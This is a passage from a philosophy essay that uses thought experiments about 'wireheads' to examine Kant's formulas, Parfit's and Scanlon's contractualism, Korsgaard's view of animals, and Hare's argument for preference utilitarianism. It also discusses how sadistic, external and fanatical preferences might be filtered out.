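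If wireheads can still think, argue and change their minds, the current leaves their agency intact, and a Kantian must object to the compulsion instead. The woman in Case D refuses the current, and a wirehead that connects her anyway seems to be acting on the maxim "Override people's wishes when I know what is good for them." It can't will that maxim as a universal law, because the rest of us might then unplug it for its own good. The wirehead could insist that its maxim mentions only the current, which raises the same problem about descriptions that the golden rule had. But if it would admit that it is connecting her for her own good, it can't honestly leave that reason out of its maxim.

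This reply works only if the agent's maxim is what matters. Parfit (2017) thinks Kant's formula shouldn't appeal to maxims in the wide sense that includes policies, because acting on a bad policy isn't always wrong. An egoist who saves a drowning child hoping for a reward is following the policy "do whatever is best for me", yet he does nothing wrong. In earlier lectures, Parfit suggests asking instead whether we could will that everyone does what we are intentionally doing. That deals well with the egoist, but it may let the wirehead describe its act narrowly again, and the wirehead would be delighted if everyone connected people.

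Requiring that agency be preserved also affects people who choose the wire. If the current ends agency, the man who wants it would be destroying something in himself that Kant thinks he has no right to destroy. Thomas Hill, whom Parfit discusses, takes Kant to mean that we must never place pleasure, or even relief from terrible misery, above rationality. Parfit replies that it would then be wrong to save all of humanity from agony if this made one person worse at crossword puzzles. He also mentions Freud, who refused morphine when he was dying so that he could think clearly. That was admirable, but taking the morphine would not have been disrespectful. Someone in incurable pain might choose the wire for the same relief. If we allow that, agency has a high value but not an absolute one, and the case against connecting everyone would depend partly on how much pleasure the wire gives.

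### What others could share

Kant states his principle in other ways that he thinks express the same law. One of them, the formula of humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the rational nature on which Kant bases moral standing, so a Martian could have it. The lying promise is wrong under this formula because the lender can't share in the end of an act that depends on deceiving him.

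Kant then describes a kingdom of ends, an ideal community of rational beings who live under common laws. Each member both makes and obeys the laws, and to imagine such a community we ignore the members' personal differences and the content of their private ends. The wirehead must therefore ask whether both it and the woman could will the wire for everyone, because she makes the law too. Likewise, before we make a law against the wire, we must ask whether the wireheads, if they can reason, could will that law with us.

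Philosophers disagree about when a person can share an end. Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill think that coercion and deception are wrong because they give the victim no chance to consent. Parfit objects that we can't always let people choose how we treat them. In his Earthquake case, you and a stranger called Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. They should save Black even if you don't consent. Parfit therefore takes Kant to be asking whether people could rationally consent to what we do, that is, whether they would have good enough reasons to accept it if they knew the facts.

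On the first interpretation, the wireheads clearly may not connect the woman in Case D. Parfit's interpretation gives a less clear answer, because the pleasure might be great enough to give her sufficient reason to accept the current, even though she doesn't. Parfit sees that a rapist could misuse his principle by claiming that his victim could rationally have consented. He therefore asks whether people could rationally have given irrevocable consent in advance, as patients did before anaesthetics when they agreed to be held down during surgery. A woman who loves ordinary life has little reason to give strangers that authority, and being glad afterwards isn't consent in advance. Parfit also acknowledges that his principle may be too paternalistic when an act affects only one person. Case D is close to such a case, so it seems safer to treat her refusal as a reason in itself than to rely entirely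 on what she could rationally have accepted.

The formula of humanity also requires more than leaving people alone. Kant says that if others are ends in themselves, their ends must as far as possible be my ends too. Sidgwick thinks this doesn't follow. Kant regards people as ends in themselves insofar as they are rational, but most of what people want comes from impulses that have nothing to do with reason. Respect for the rational part of someone doesn't obviously require us to serve the rest. A craving for electric current is a good example of a nonrational impulse.

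A Kantian could answer that respecting a capacity for choice partly means caring about how its owner uses it. If a wirehead has considered other lives and chosen this one, cutting the current overrides its choice. This is plausible for wireheads that can reflect, though it is a better reason to leave them alone in Case A than to give them our fuel in Case B. The argument doesn't apply to wireheads that can't reflect.

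### Korsgaard on beings that cannot legislate

Christine Korsgaard thinks that Kant drew the wrong conclusion from his own premises when he classed beings without reason as "things". In "Fellow Creatures", the title of a 2004 lecture and a 2018 book, she argues roughly as follows:

1. When I choose to pursue something, such as relief from a toothache, I treat it as worth pursuing, and as something that gives other people reasons too.
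2. What makes it worth pursuing is that it is good for me.
3. Relief from pain is good for me because I am a creature for whom things can go well or badly, not because I can reason.
4. So in making choices of this kind, I treat the good of such a creature as mattering for its own sake.
5. Other animals are also creatures of this kind, so I must treat their good as mattering for its own sake.

According to Korsgaard, Kant failed to distinguish between being able to make laws that bind others and having a good that those laws must protect. She considers both to be ways of being an end in itself, but only the second applies to animals.

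A Kantian might object to step 4 on the grounds that only a rational being's choice gives things value. But my choice may explain only how the law came about. I wanted the toothache to stop because it hurt, and it would have hurt just as much if I had been unable to reason. The argument may not persuade a Kantian who insists that reasons given to others must come from someone who can claim them, but it shows that a Kantian needn't make the ability to reason a condition of protection.

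On Korsgaard's view, a wirehead that can't question its desires would not be a mere thing, but it is less clear what we should do for it. Korsgaard connects an animal's good both with functioning well as the kind of creature it is and with how things are from its own point of view. In a healthy animal, these usually go together, since food that keeps it alive also tastes good. The wire separates them, so we could know that the wirehead's good matters and still not know whether to leave the current on.

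### What everyone could rationally will

Philosophers have suggested several ways to stop powerful people from passing the universal law test. Thomas Nagel asks us to imagine being in everyone else's position as well as our own. Rawls would put us behind a veil of ignorance. Scanlon would ask whether everyone could rationally will the maxim as a law, rather than just the person acting on it. Parfit doubts that Kant meant any of this, because Kant states his formula nearly twenty times without mentioning what everyone could will. But Parfit thinks Scanlon's question improves the formula.

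Parfit's own theory, Kantian contractualism, develops that idea. Setiya quotes its central formula in *Wrong-making Reasons*: "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will." Slave owners might will a principle that allowed slavery, but slaves couldn't rationally will it. The formula is close to Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject, and Parfit argues that the best version of Kant's theory coincides with that test.

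The result now depends on what people could *rationally* will. On a desire-based theory, our reasons come from our present desires or aims, and on a self-interest theory, from our own good. Parfit thinks either theory would ruin a principle of this kind. In the Earthquake case, you want to keep your leg and Black wants to live. Whichever of you the rescuers save, the other couldn't rationally agree, so anything the rescuers did would be wrong under the principle. In Case B, we would reach the same deadlock in a hard winter, when we and the wireheads both needed the fuel.

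Parfit instead holds that reasons come from facts about what is worth having or doing, including the well-being of other people. Because Black's life matters as much as yours and losing a leg is much less bad than dying, you could rationally agree to let Black be rescued, but Black couldn't rationally agree to die to save your leg. In Case B, this reasoning rules out using the fuel to heat our swimming pools, as Scanlon's test did.

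Parfit claims that we must ignore our beliefs about which acts are wrong when we judge what people could rationally accept, and that the two kinds of judgment can differ. This is his reply to critics who may suspect that he decides what is right first and then calls it rational to accept. Many people think we may save five lives by an act that kills one person, White, as a side effect, but not by using her death as a means. Yet White has no more reason to refuse being killed as a means than as a side effect. If anything, being killed as a means is better for her, because her death would at least do some good. So people who object only to using her death as a means can't be basing their view of what she could rationally accept on that objection.

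This is a good defence against the charge of covertly assuming beliefs about right and wrong. But it still allows beliefs about what makes life worth living, which are what we and the wireheads disagree about. Suppose we think friendship and knowledge are worth having whether or not anyone wants them. We might then conclude that every wirehead has good enough reason to accept the principle "Take everyone off the wire", even though they would all hate it. A reflective wirehead could argue just as sincerely that we all have good enough reason to accept being put on the wire.

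Parfit can say that at most one side is right about these reasons, and that he never meant rational consent to depend on either side's opinion. He can add that his theory gives some weight to desires, because satisfying them brings pleasure and frustrating them causes distress, so the wireheads have a strong reason to keep the current. But people who have to act must use some view about what is worth wanting, and they will naturally use their own. According to the London Review of Books' *On What Matters*, R. M. Hare called himself a Kantian while arguing that the coherent part of Kant was utilitarian. He tried to work from preferences alone, without any view about what is worth wanting.

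## Hare's argument: taking on the other's preferences

The Oxford philosopher Richard Hare (1919–2002) wanted to show that moral questions have rational answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he agreed with the emotivists, who treated moral judgements as expressions of feeling, that there are no moral facts. From Kant he learned that reason applies to commands as well as to beliefs. He combined these ideas in an argument for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by strength. If the argument works, we can find out what we owe a wirehead without first deciding whether its preference for the wire is a good one.

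An early version, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is about debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B just decides to put A in prison, Hare may have no argument against him. But if B thinks he *ought* to do it, he commits himself to a principle about creditors and debtors in general, which implies that C should put B in prison too. B probably can't accept that. The argument applies even if B has no debts, because the principle also covers what should happen to him if he were in A's position.

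This argument works on B because he hates the idea of prison. It wouldn't work on a fanatic who was willing to go to prison for the ideal of punishing debtors. A similar argument wouldn't work on a wirehead that was willing for others to connect it under any circumstances, as we saw with Gensler's test. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tries to fix this problem by having B take on A's preferences as well as A's debts.

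### The steps of the argument

The later argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who sincerely judges that a person ought to do something prescribes that the person do it, and to prescribe something is to prefer that it happen.
2. Whoever makes a moral judgement about one situation must make the same judgement about every situation with the same general features, including imaginary ones in which the people have changed places.
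3. In those imaginary situations I have the other person's character and motives, so I want whatever that person actually wants now.
4. If I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical situation, I now have a preference about that situation, with the same direction and strength.
5. When my preferences conflict, it is rational for me to follow the stronger side.
6. So if I am rational and fully informed, and I make a moral judgement, I will prescribe whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength.

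The usual objection to step 1 is that people often think they ought to do something and then don't do it. Hare answered that some of them are psychologically unable to, while others are using "ought" without its full force. Prescribing may also be different from preferring, since a smoker can accept a rule against smoking and still prefer to smoke.

Step 2 uses only a modest form of universalisability, which rules out judging two cases differently just because different people occupy the roles. J. L. Mackie thought that an earlier version of the argument relied on more than this, because the meaning of moral words might commit us to ignoring who is who, but not to imagining ourselves in other people's places, let alone with their preferences. Elstein (2013) defends Hare's theory in *Prescriptions and Universalizability* and replies that Hare needs only the modest form in *Moral Thinking*.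 The idea that we must take on other people's preferences comes from step 4.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives a numerical example. A lecturer has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at her department, but they haven't set a time. The secretary phones her at home to say that the students are already waiting. The weather is beautiful, so the lecturer would much rather cycle than drive, but the students want her to come as soon as possible. Suppose her preference for cycling has a strength of +4, John's preference against it is −3 and Mary's is −2. (This assumes that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, which Hare more or less takes for granted.) The sum is −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell her to drive.

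Hare wants her to reach the same answer by thinking about what she can prescribe. She imagines being John, with his body, beliefs and desires, and finds that she would oppose cycling at −3. Step 4 then implies that she now opposes cycling at −3 for the situation in which she is John. In the same way, she comes to oppose it at −2 for the situation in which she is Mary. She still has her original preference for cycling, at +4. Hare says she should weigh these preferences as she would any conflicting desires of her own, and since the two against cycling are together stronger, she should take the car.

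### Conditional Reflection

The argument depends most on step 4, because that step turns other people's preferences into preferences of the lecturer's own. Hare stated this principle without naming it, and Allan Gibbard later called it Conditional Reflection in his reconstruction of the argument. Hare liked this reconstruction and said that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right" (cited in Daskal 2019, *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*).

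Hare builds up to the principle from the case of suffering. If I am suffering, I want it to stop. If I really understand that I would suffer in some other situation, I plausibly want it to stop there too. Someone who said "I know exactly how agonising it would be for me, and I don't mind at all" would seem not to have understood. Hare then extends this to preferences in general.

He also appeals to the meaning of "I", which he thinks is partly prescriptive. To call someone "I", even in imagination, is to care about satisfying that person's preferences much more than a stranger's. So when the lecturer supposes that she is John, she can't be indifferent to what she would want as John.

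If Hare is right, the determined wirehead passed Gensler's test only because it failed to grasp how strong the dread would be. The same principle applies to the woman who loves ordinary life. If she fully understands how much a wirehead wants its current, she must now prefer that the current stay on if she were that wirehead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a difficulty with the prescriptive "I" by imagining being Napoleon, who wanted to win at Waterloo. If calling myself "I" in that role means fully endorsing what I would want there, I can't want Napoleon to lose in the case where I am Napoleon, so I can't prescribe that anyone like him should lose. Hare needs a weaker claim, that I must give Napoleon's wish some weight, but no more than I give to the wishes I would have in the other roles. Utilitarianism requires exactly this weighting, but it isn't obvious how the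 meanings of "ought" and "I" could guarantee it.

Rabinowicz suggests that Conditional Reflection might be a requirement of rationality that a well-integrated person would meet, rather than a truth about the meaning of "I". Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known argument for a similar principle about beliefs. He showed that if I know what I would believe in some situation but don't have matching conditional beliefs now, someone could offer me a set of bets on which I would be certain to lose money. But this argument works only if the situation has some chance of arising, and the lecturer has no chance of occupying exactly John's position, so she could ignore what she would want as John without risking such a loss.

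The most familiar counterexamples involve corrupted preferences. If I were a sadist, I would want to hurt people, but knowing this doesn't make me want my sadistic self to hurt them. The students' wish to stop waiting is reasonable, so their example isn't open to the objection that it relies on a corrupted preference.

### The missing conflict

Even if we accept Conditional Reflection, the lecturer's preferences may not conflict. She prefers to cycle as things are, but not to cycle if she were John or if she were Mary. Similarly, someone who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't has nothing to weigh up. If the lecturer cycles, she satisfies her preference about the actual situation and frustrates neither of the other two, because she isn't John or Mary. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem and credits G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) with finding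 it.

Hare's comparison with ordinary decisions hides the problem. In his example, a motorist wants to move a bicycle so he can park. If the bicycle were his, he would put up with the nuisance of moving it to get the parking space. His preference for parking and his preference against moving the bicycle would both be about the situation he was in. But if the bicycle belongs to someone else who doesn't want it moved, the motorist's preference against moving it is about a situation in which he is the cyclist, and moving the bicycle now doesn't frustrate that preference.

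Universalisability can create the missing conflict between the agent's preferences about different situations, because a moral judgement must prescribe the same thing in all of them. As Rabinowicz understands Hare, the agent takes one of his preferences and tries to extend it to the other situations. If it is stronger than his existing preference about each one, he can prescribe the same act in every situation. Otherwise, he tries extending another preference.

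With only one student, this gives the utilitarian answer. The lecturer's +4 outweighs the −3 she would have as John, both when she extends the +4 to the situation in which she is John and when she tries to extend the −3 to the actual situation. So she can prescribe cycling in both situations but not driving in both, and the sum of +1 also favours cycling.

When there are two students, the method breaks down.

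| Imagined situation | Preference she already has about it | Result when she extends her +4 for cycling |
|---|---|---|
| She is John | −3 | Cycling wins, 4 to 3 |
| She is Mary | −2 | Cycling wins, 4 to 2 |

John's and Mary's combined preferences outweigh hers, but she considers each in a separate imagined situation. Her preference outweighs each of theirs taken alone, so she can set off on her bicycle even though the sum is −1.

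Elstein thinks Schueler misread Hare, who does use universalisability to carry the agent's preference into the hypothetical situation before comparing anything. But he agrees with Persson that the procedure fails in larger groups, and he describes another way it can fail. Suppose the agent and Bill each favour an act at +3, and Carol opposes it at −4. When the agent imagines being Carol, her preference outweighs his own, so he can't say he ought to act. When he imagines being Bill, he is no longer considering Carol's objection, so he can't say he ought not to act. On Elstein's reading of Hare, the act is then optional, even though the preferences sum to +2.

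### Filling the gap

Persson suggested adding a veil of ignorance that is essentially Harsanyi's. After acquiring the three preferences, the lecturer pretends not to know whether she is herself, John or Mary, and gives each a chance of one in three. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so she drives.

Hare didn't want his argument to depend on pretence. Persson saw the difficulty himself, since a rational person should use all the relevant information she has and the veil requires her to ignore some of it. Rabinowicz puts it as "pretence in, pretence out", meaning that if the lecturer only pretends to accept a premise, she won't really accept the conclusion. One could reply that a judge can set aside evidence without pretending never to have heard it, but she does this because she thinks it is fair, and Hare hoped to reach utilitarianism without a separate principle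 of fairness. In a variant, one supposes instead that all the role-reversed situations are real. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg rejected this in 1996, and Rabinowicz rejects it again in *Odwracanie ról. Odpowiedź na artykuł Krzysztofa Saji* (2010), a reply to Krzysztof Saja. Hare offered his own repair in 1989, but neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein thinks much of it.

Rabinowicz and Strömberg write the lecturer's preferences as a list, (+4, −3, −2), with one entry for each situation. To make a moral judgement she needs a uniform list, (x, x, x). Their own proposal, which doesn't involve pretence, is that she get there by changing her preferences as little as possible. Philosophers often give the same advice about beliefs when new information forces us to revise them.

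To find the smallest change we need a measure of distance. The ordinary Euclidean measure squares the difference at each place in the list, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the total. The lecturer therefore needs the value of x that makes this as small as possible:

(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²

The total is smallest when (x − 4) + (x + 3) + (x + 2) = 0, so 3x + 1 = 0 and x = −1/3. Her new preference is against cycling, so she drives. This value is the average of the original three, and Rabinowicz and Strömberg proved that the Euclidean measure always gives the average. In a group of fixed size, the average is positive exactly when the sum is positive, so the result always agrees with preference utilitarianism. If the lecturer had several ways to travel, she could average the preferences for each and choose the one with the highest average.

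In this version, universalisability requires both that the final list be uniform and that the measure of distance be impartial. The lecturer therefore can't treat a change in her preference about the actual situation as larger than an equal change in her preference about being John.

But other measures are impartial too. The city-block measure adds up the differences. Rabinowicz gives the example of (+6, 0, −3), where the average is +1. Moving everything to +1 takes 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 units of change, but moving everything to 0 takes only 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. On this measure the agent should therefore be indifferent to an act that a utilitarian would recommend. Replacing the +6 with +600 would make no difference, because with an odd number of people the middle value always requires the least total change. With two people the measure may not give an answer. For (+3, −2), every value from −2 to +3 requires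 the same total change.

We could also look only at the largest single change and try to keep it small. The three measures give these results:

| Measure of distance | Lecturer's case (+4, −3, −2) | Rabinowicz's other case (+6, 0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −1/3 | +1 |
| City-block | −2 | 0 |
| Largest single change | +1/2 | +1½ |

The lecturer should drive according to the Euclidean and city-block measures, but cycle according to the last measure. So the argument leads to utilitarianism only if there is a reason to prefer the Euclidean measure. Rabinowicz points out that because this measure squares the differences, it gives extra weight to large ones, and so tends to avoid leaving one person's preference much further from the outcome than another's. That looks like a concern for fairness, but preference utilitarians care only about the amount of satisfaction, not who gets it. Rabinowicz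 says he wishes he knew why this measure in particular should produce the utilitarian answer.

Elstein's explanation is that we already average our own desires when they conflict, since we give a very strong desire proportionately more weight. The Euclidean measure would extend this habit to other people's desires. This explains why a utilitarian would choose the measure, but it doesn't help persuade someone who doubts that we should treat several people's desires like one person's.

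It is also unclear why we should be conservative about preferences. When I give up a belief, I give up something I take to be true, so I have a reason not to give up more than I must. Giving up a preference needn't involve such a loss. Rabinowicz suggests that large changes of preference may be harder to bring about than small ones. Even if they are, it would be strange if the lecturer's duty to the students depended on which change took less effort.

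Elstein's own repair is simpler. The lecturer extends all three preferences at once instead of one at a time, so her +4, −3 and −2 all apply to the actual situation, the one in which she is John and the one in which she is Mary. In each situation, these conflicting preferences add up to +4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so she prescribes driving in all three situations.

She can accept all three without contradiction because each is only *pro tanto*, meaning that it reflects one aspect of the case. She ought to cycle insofar as she would enjoy it, and ought not to insofar as it keeps John waiting. Hare never discussed moral judgements of this kind. He did allow that we can override simple everyday principles, but only because they may not apply in a particular case. A *pro tanto* judgement, by contrast, still has weight even when other considerations outweigh it.

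Rabinowicz considers this closer to Hare than the proposal he made with Strömberg, and somewhat less question-begging. But he doesn't know what entitles the lecturer to universalise each preference separately. She has to universalise her final moral judgement, but her wish to cycle isn't a moral judgement.

Elstein answers that the lecturer turns her preference into one by treating it as a moral reason. If I think something gives me a moral reason to act, I am committed to thinking that the act would be right if there were no reasons against it, and to thinking the same about every similar situation. This seems right about moral reasons, but Elstein's answer assumes that the lecturer will treat all her preferences as moral reasons, including the ones she acquired by imagining being someone else.

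In *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, a review of Hare's book, Munzer (1984) doubts that logic can make her do this. His example is someone who judges acts by whether they are acceptable to God. This person can prescribe acts and apply the same standard to everyone, whatever their role. Hare could reply that her judgement expresses a preference, and that she will acquire opposing preferences when she imagines being other people. But she may regard these as temptations. Showing that she must count them as moral reasons seems to require a moral premise as well as an understanding of the word "ought".

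### Is it really a different situation?

Zeno Vendler thought there was no gap to fill. On his view, when the lecturer imagines being John, she imagines the same situation from John's point of view, not a different world in which something called "I" has moved into John's body. Vendler follows Hume in saying that we never find a separate "I" among our experiences, so once the lecturer has imagined all of John's experiences, there is nothing else to transfer. Her preferences are then all about one situation, and they conflict straight away.

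Rabinowicz finds this account of imagination attractive but thinks it makes matters worse for Hare. Conditional Reflection is plausible because people's concern for themselves extends to situations they might have been in. The lecturer cares what would happen to her if she were ill or poor. But if imagining being John is only a way of representing John's experiences, she isn't imagining something that could happen to *her*. She can fully understand what he wants without acquiring a preference of her own, unless she already cares about him.

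This creates a dilemma for Hare. If changing roles puts the lecturer in a different situation, her preferences don't conflict until she universalises them. If it changes only her perspective, self-concern no longer gives her a reason to take on the students' preferences.

Elstein instead objects that Vendler's version makes no use of universalisability. Without it, the argument would contain nothing specifically moral, and anyone who understood what a preference was would have to be a utilitarian, which is hard to believe. Vendler therefore needs to assume that morality requires us to be indifferent between points of view, which is already a substantial principle of impartiality.

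Elstein tries to rescue Hare's version with the idea of a centred world, which is a possible world together with a location in it that represents somebody's point of view. The lecturer's position and John's are different centred worlds within the same possible world. Elstein thinks Conditional Reflection can apply to centred worlds because prudence does. We do sometimes care about such differences. For example, a patient who has lost his memory might know that the person in bed 3 is about to have an operation and very much want to know whether he is that person. But for all the patient knows, he is, whereas the lecturer knows that she isn't John. The example shows that self-concern can depend on point of view, but not that it must extend to points of view we know to be someone else's.

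Hare held that "I might be Napoleon" is true. The world in which he was Napoleon would differ from this one, though not in its general features. He even said he could consider being a mountain or a stove, but that there would be no point because he couldn't care what happened to him if he became one.

### Three wireheads and a power supply

We can apply the method to people who want very different things. Suppose the woman who loves ordinary life wants the only spare power supply for her workshop, and three wireheads want it for their machines. Her preference for taking it has a strength of +8, and each wirehead's preference against her taking it has a strength of −3. The sum is 8 − 3 − 3 − 3 = −1, so the wireheads should have it.

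She has to imagine wanting the current as each wirehead does, and she then acquires three preferences of −3. She doesn't have to like the wire or imagine enjoying it with her present character, and she can go on thinking that life on the wire is a dreadful waste. (If she also *prefers* that nobody live like that, Hare may have to count this as a further preference, which raises the question of how to treat preferences about other people's lives.) The purpose of the power supply makes no difference to the sum. As Hare says in a passage Munzer quotes, "equal preferences count equally, whatever their content".

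The gap in the argument affects who gets the power supply here. If she compares her preference with theirs one at a time, her 8 outweighs each wirehead's 3 and she keeps it. With Persson's veil or the Euclidean measure she gets an average of −1/4, and with Elstein's method a sum of −1, so the wireheads get the power supply. If there were only two wireheads, the sum would be +2 and she could keep it.

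Comparing people one at a time is a defensible way to decide such a case, and Scanlon's test works in much the same way. He would consider more than how strongly people feel, but his test would favour the woman if losing the power supply were a much greater burden for her than for any one wirehead. So Hare's procedure fails as an argument for utilitarianism, but a contractualist might think it gives the right answer. To defend adding up preferences across people, Hare's supporters have to show that we should combine the preferences of three wireheads as we would combine three preferences of one person.

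The method does remove the clash that arose when each side consulted its own wishes. A wirehead that reasoned in the same way would start from its own −3, add the preferences of the other wireheads and the woman, and reach the same total of −1. With only two wireheads, it would reach +2 and have to let her keep the power supply. Each wirehead would get the same answer as the woman because they would all use the same list of preferences. Kant's test was also supposed to give everyone the same answer, but both it and Parfit's version needed a prior view about what is valuable.

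Hare's method also gives an unusually simple answer to the question of whom we must consider. A being's preferences go into the sum if our act would satisfy or frustrate them, whether or not the being can follow a moral rule, repay a favour or reason about its ends. A wirehead that could never use the method would still count at −3. Hare even applied the method to people who might never exist.

The answer is less clear for the agent without experience that we considered earlier. Hare says that if I don't feel another person's preference with the same intensity, I haven't fully represented their situation. If the agent has goals but feels nothing, it is hard to know what I should try to feel. But Hare recognises that choices and actions can reveal preferences, and many human preferences aren't felt all the time. A utilitarian who identified preferences by choices could include the agent, while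 one who identified them by feelings would probably treat it like the stove.

### What the argument would prove

If the argument were sound, two people who disagreed about a moral question could settle it by finding out what everyone affected wants and how strongly. Neither could object that the other had the wrong values, because anyone who made a moral judgement, knew the facts and reasoned consistently would have to be a preference utilitarian. The premises are supposed to come only from logic and the meanings of words, and Munzer thinks that drawing such a strong conclusion from them is a reason to suspect a gap in the argument. Hare accepts Hume's view that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is", so it is puzzling that he reaches a substantive moral theory without starting from any moral commitment.

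Daskal also thinks that Hare's argument has an important problem, and defends a more limited one. The limited argument constrains the moral judgements we can make, but leads to utilitarianism only if we combine it with other arguments. This aim seems more realistic. Conditional Reflection gives us some reason to think that anyone who fully understands another's suffering and imagines being in that position cannot remain indifferent to it, but it is much less clear that we must add everyone's preferences together.

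Hare also admits that his argument doesn't bind someone who makes no moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is how he tries to respect Hume's view. The facts about what people want don't by themselves commit me to any "ought", because I can decline to moralise. The woman could take the power supply without contradicting herself if she said only "I want it" and not "I ought to take it".

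Hare thinks that we usually have self-interested reasons for bringing people up to accept moral principles, though he doesn't claim that being moral always pays. A wirehead with a secure supply of electricity might have very little to gain from being moral. Elstein tries to show that it still couldn't opt out of morality. He argues that universalisability comes from the nature of agency, which we can't give up, rather than from the meaning of moral words, which we could stop using. His argument, like Gewirth's, starts from what any agent must accept, so it wouldn't apply to a wirehead that had lost the ability to act for reasons.

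If a wirehead declines to moralise, it can't complain that we ought to have left its current on. But its preference still counts in everyone else's calculation. The woman who loves ordinary life must count it at −3 if she wants to claim that she *ought* to have the power supply.

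## Which preferences count: sadists, fanatics and contented wireheads

Hare's calculation gives weight to every preference, whatever it is for. Suppose a guard at the wirehead colony likes to interrupt the current because he enjoys watching the wireheads suffer. His wish counts like any other, so the wireheads are safe only if their opposing preferences are stronger in total. Most people would say his wish shouldn't count at all.

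People who give a sadistic guard's cruel preferences no weight can still accept that he has moral standing. If he breaks his leg, his pain matters as much as anyone's. So a being's interests can count for its own sake even if some of its preferences don't. Philosophers have proposed several tests for excluding such preferences, and each might exclude a wirehead's wish for electrical stimulation, or some of our own wishes if a wirehead applied it to us.

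### Ill will

John Harsanyi was a preference utilitarian, but in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) he excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or resentment. He argued that utilitarians want to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another for fun. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't, and its preferences don't count.

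Utilitarians who count malicious preferences usually reply that these will be outweighed anyway, because victims suffer more than sadists enjoy. But with enough sadists, the total can still favor cruelty. If a victim's preference against torture has a strength of −100 and each spectator's preference for it is +1, a crowd of 101 is enough to justify the torture. Hare argued that chariot races would have excited the Roman crowds just as much as the games did. He was probably right, but his argument makes the wrongness of the games depend on whether the crowd would have enjoyed something else. Harsanyi's filter protects the victim even if the crowd enjoys only cruelty.

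In Case A, the wirehead's preference passes the filter because it wants its electric current and doesn't care whether anyone suffers. Our wish to disconnect it fails if it comes from disgust or envy, but passes if we sincerely pity the wireheads. If the wireheads applied the same filter to us, they could ignore our hostility, but the wish of any wirehead to connect us for our own good would also pass.

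### Imagining being a sadist

The guard is also a problem for Conditional Reflection. I know that if I were the guard, I would want to hear the wireheads cry out, so the principle implies that I should now want this to happen in the case where I am the guard. Most of us don't want this, and we hope that if we ever became like him, someone would stop us from acting on that desire.

Hare could reply that we acquire the wish but don't notice it, because our concern for the victims is much stronger. We can test this by imagining that the cries come from a recording and the guard is fooled. We may now be willing to let him enjoy himself, or at least feel less sure that his enjoyment counts for nothing. But he wants real suffering, and we still have no wish for him to get it. So it seems possible to care about a sadist's happiness without taking on his preference.

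If the objection succeeds, understanding a preference isn't enough to make us share it. The woman who loves ordinary life and the wirehead could then each disown the other's preference, as they could under Gensler's test. But people disown many harmless preferences in this way. A devout believer may hope her friends would stop her from leaving her church, but that doesn't make an atheist's preferences corrupt.

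The guard's preference is corrupt because it is a preference for another being's suffering. The wirehead doesn't want anyone to suffer, and in Case A it can get what it wants without anyone losing anything. Its preference might still be defective if the current has damaged its judgement or left it unaware of the alternatives.

### Preferences about how others live

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguishes personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. He imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, Dworkin says, it counts the swimmers twice, because each swimmer benefits from her own preference and from those of her admirers. Likewise, if racists want black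 people to have less, counting that preference puts black people at a disadvantage. How well someone does then depends partly on how much other people respect her, although utilitarians promise to treat everyone as equals.

H. L. A. Hart replied that an admirer is another person with a wish of his own, so leaving him out would be undercounting. Hart seems right about the counting. Dworkin's other worry, about respect, is more convincing, because it is unfair for someone to lose the pool merely because her neighbours despise her.

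Dworkin's filter clearly favors leaving the wirehead connected in Case A. The wish to keep one's own current on is about as personal as a preference can be, while nearly all our reasons for disconnecting a wirehead concern how someone else lives. With those reasons removed, the only preferences left in favor of disconnection belong to people who want the machines for scrap.

However, the same filter could favour a wirehead over us, because many of our strongest wishes are for other people. Suppose only +2 of the woman's +8 preference for the power supply to her workshop was about her own life, and the rest was a hope of making furniture for poor families. After filtering, a single wirehead at −3 would outweigh her, because it cares about nobody else and so keeps its full score. It would be strange for morality to weaken people's claims in proportion to their generosity. Dworkin designed the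 filter for judging the arguments that governments may use, where it is more plausible.

A narrower filter would exclude only the wish that other people live in ways they reject. That would protect the wireheads from our reformers and the woman from theirs, while still giving full weight to her wish to make furniture. But it assumes that each of us has a special claim to decide about our own life, and a utilitarian would want an argument for that.

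### Hare's fanatic

The man who would go to prison for the ideal of punishing debtors is a mild example of a fanatic. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare also considers a Nazi who believes that Jews should be exterminated and accepts that he should be too if he turned out to be Jewish. LeBon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, explains why Hare's 1963 argument can't refute him. The Nazi has to imagine being in a Jew's social position, with a Jew's likes and dislikes, but he keeps his own ideals. If his ideal is stronger than the aversion to death he would feel in that position, he can consistently prescribe his own extermination.

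In Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Nazi must take on his victim's ideals too, and his own ideal becomes one preference among many. Suppose the Nazi's ideal has a strength of +100 and the victim's wish to live has a strength of −90. On Hare's 1963 view, the Nazi passes the test because 100 is more than 90. On his 1981 view, we must also count the victim's conviction that nobody should die for their ancestry. If that has a strength of −30, the total is −20 with one victim, and it would be far lower with the millions the Nazi wants to kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare came to consider it a kind of egoism to let one's own ideals override the stronger or more widespread wishes of others.

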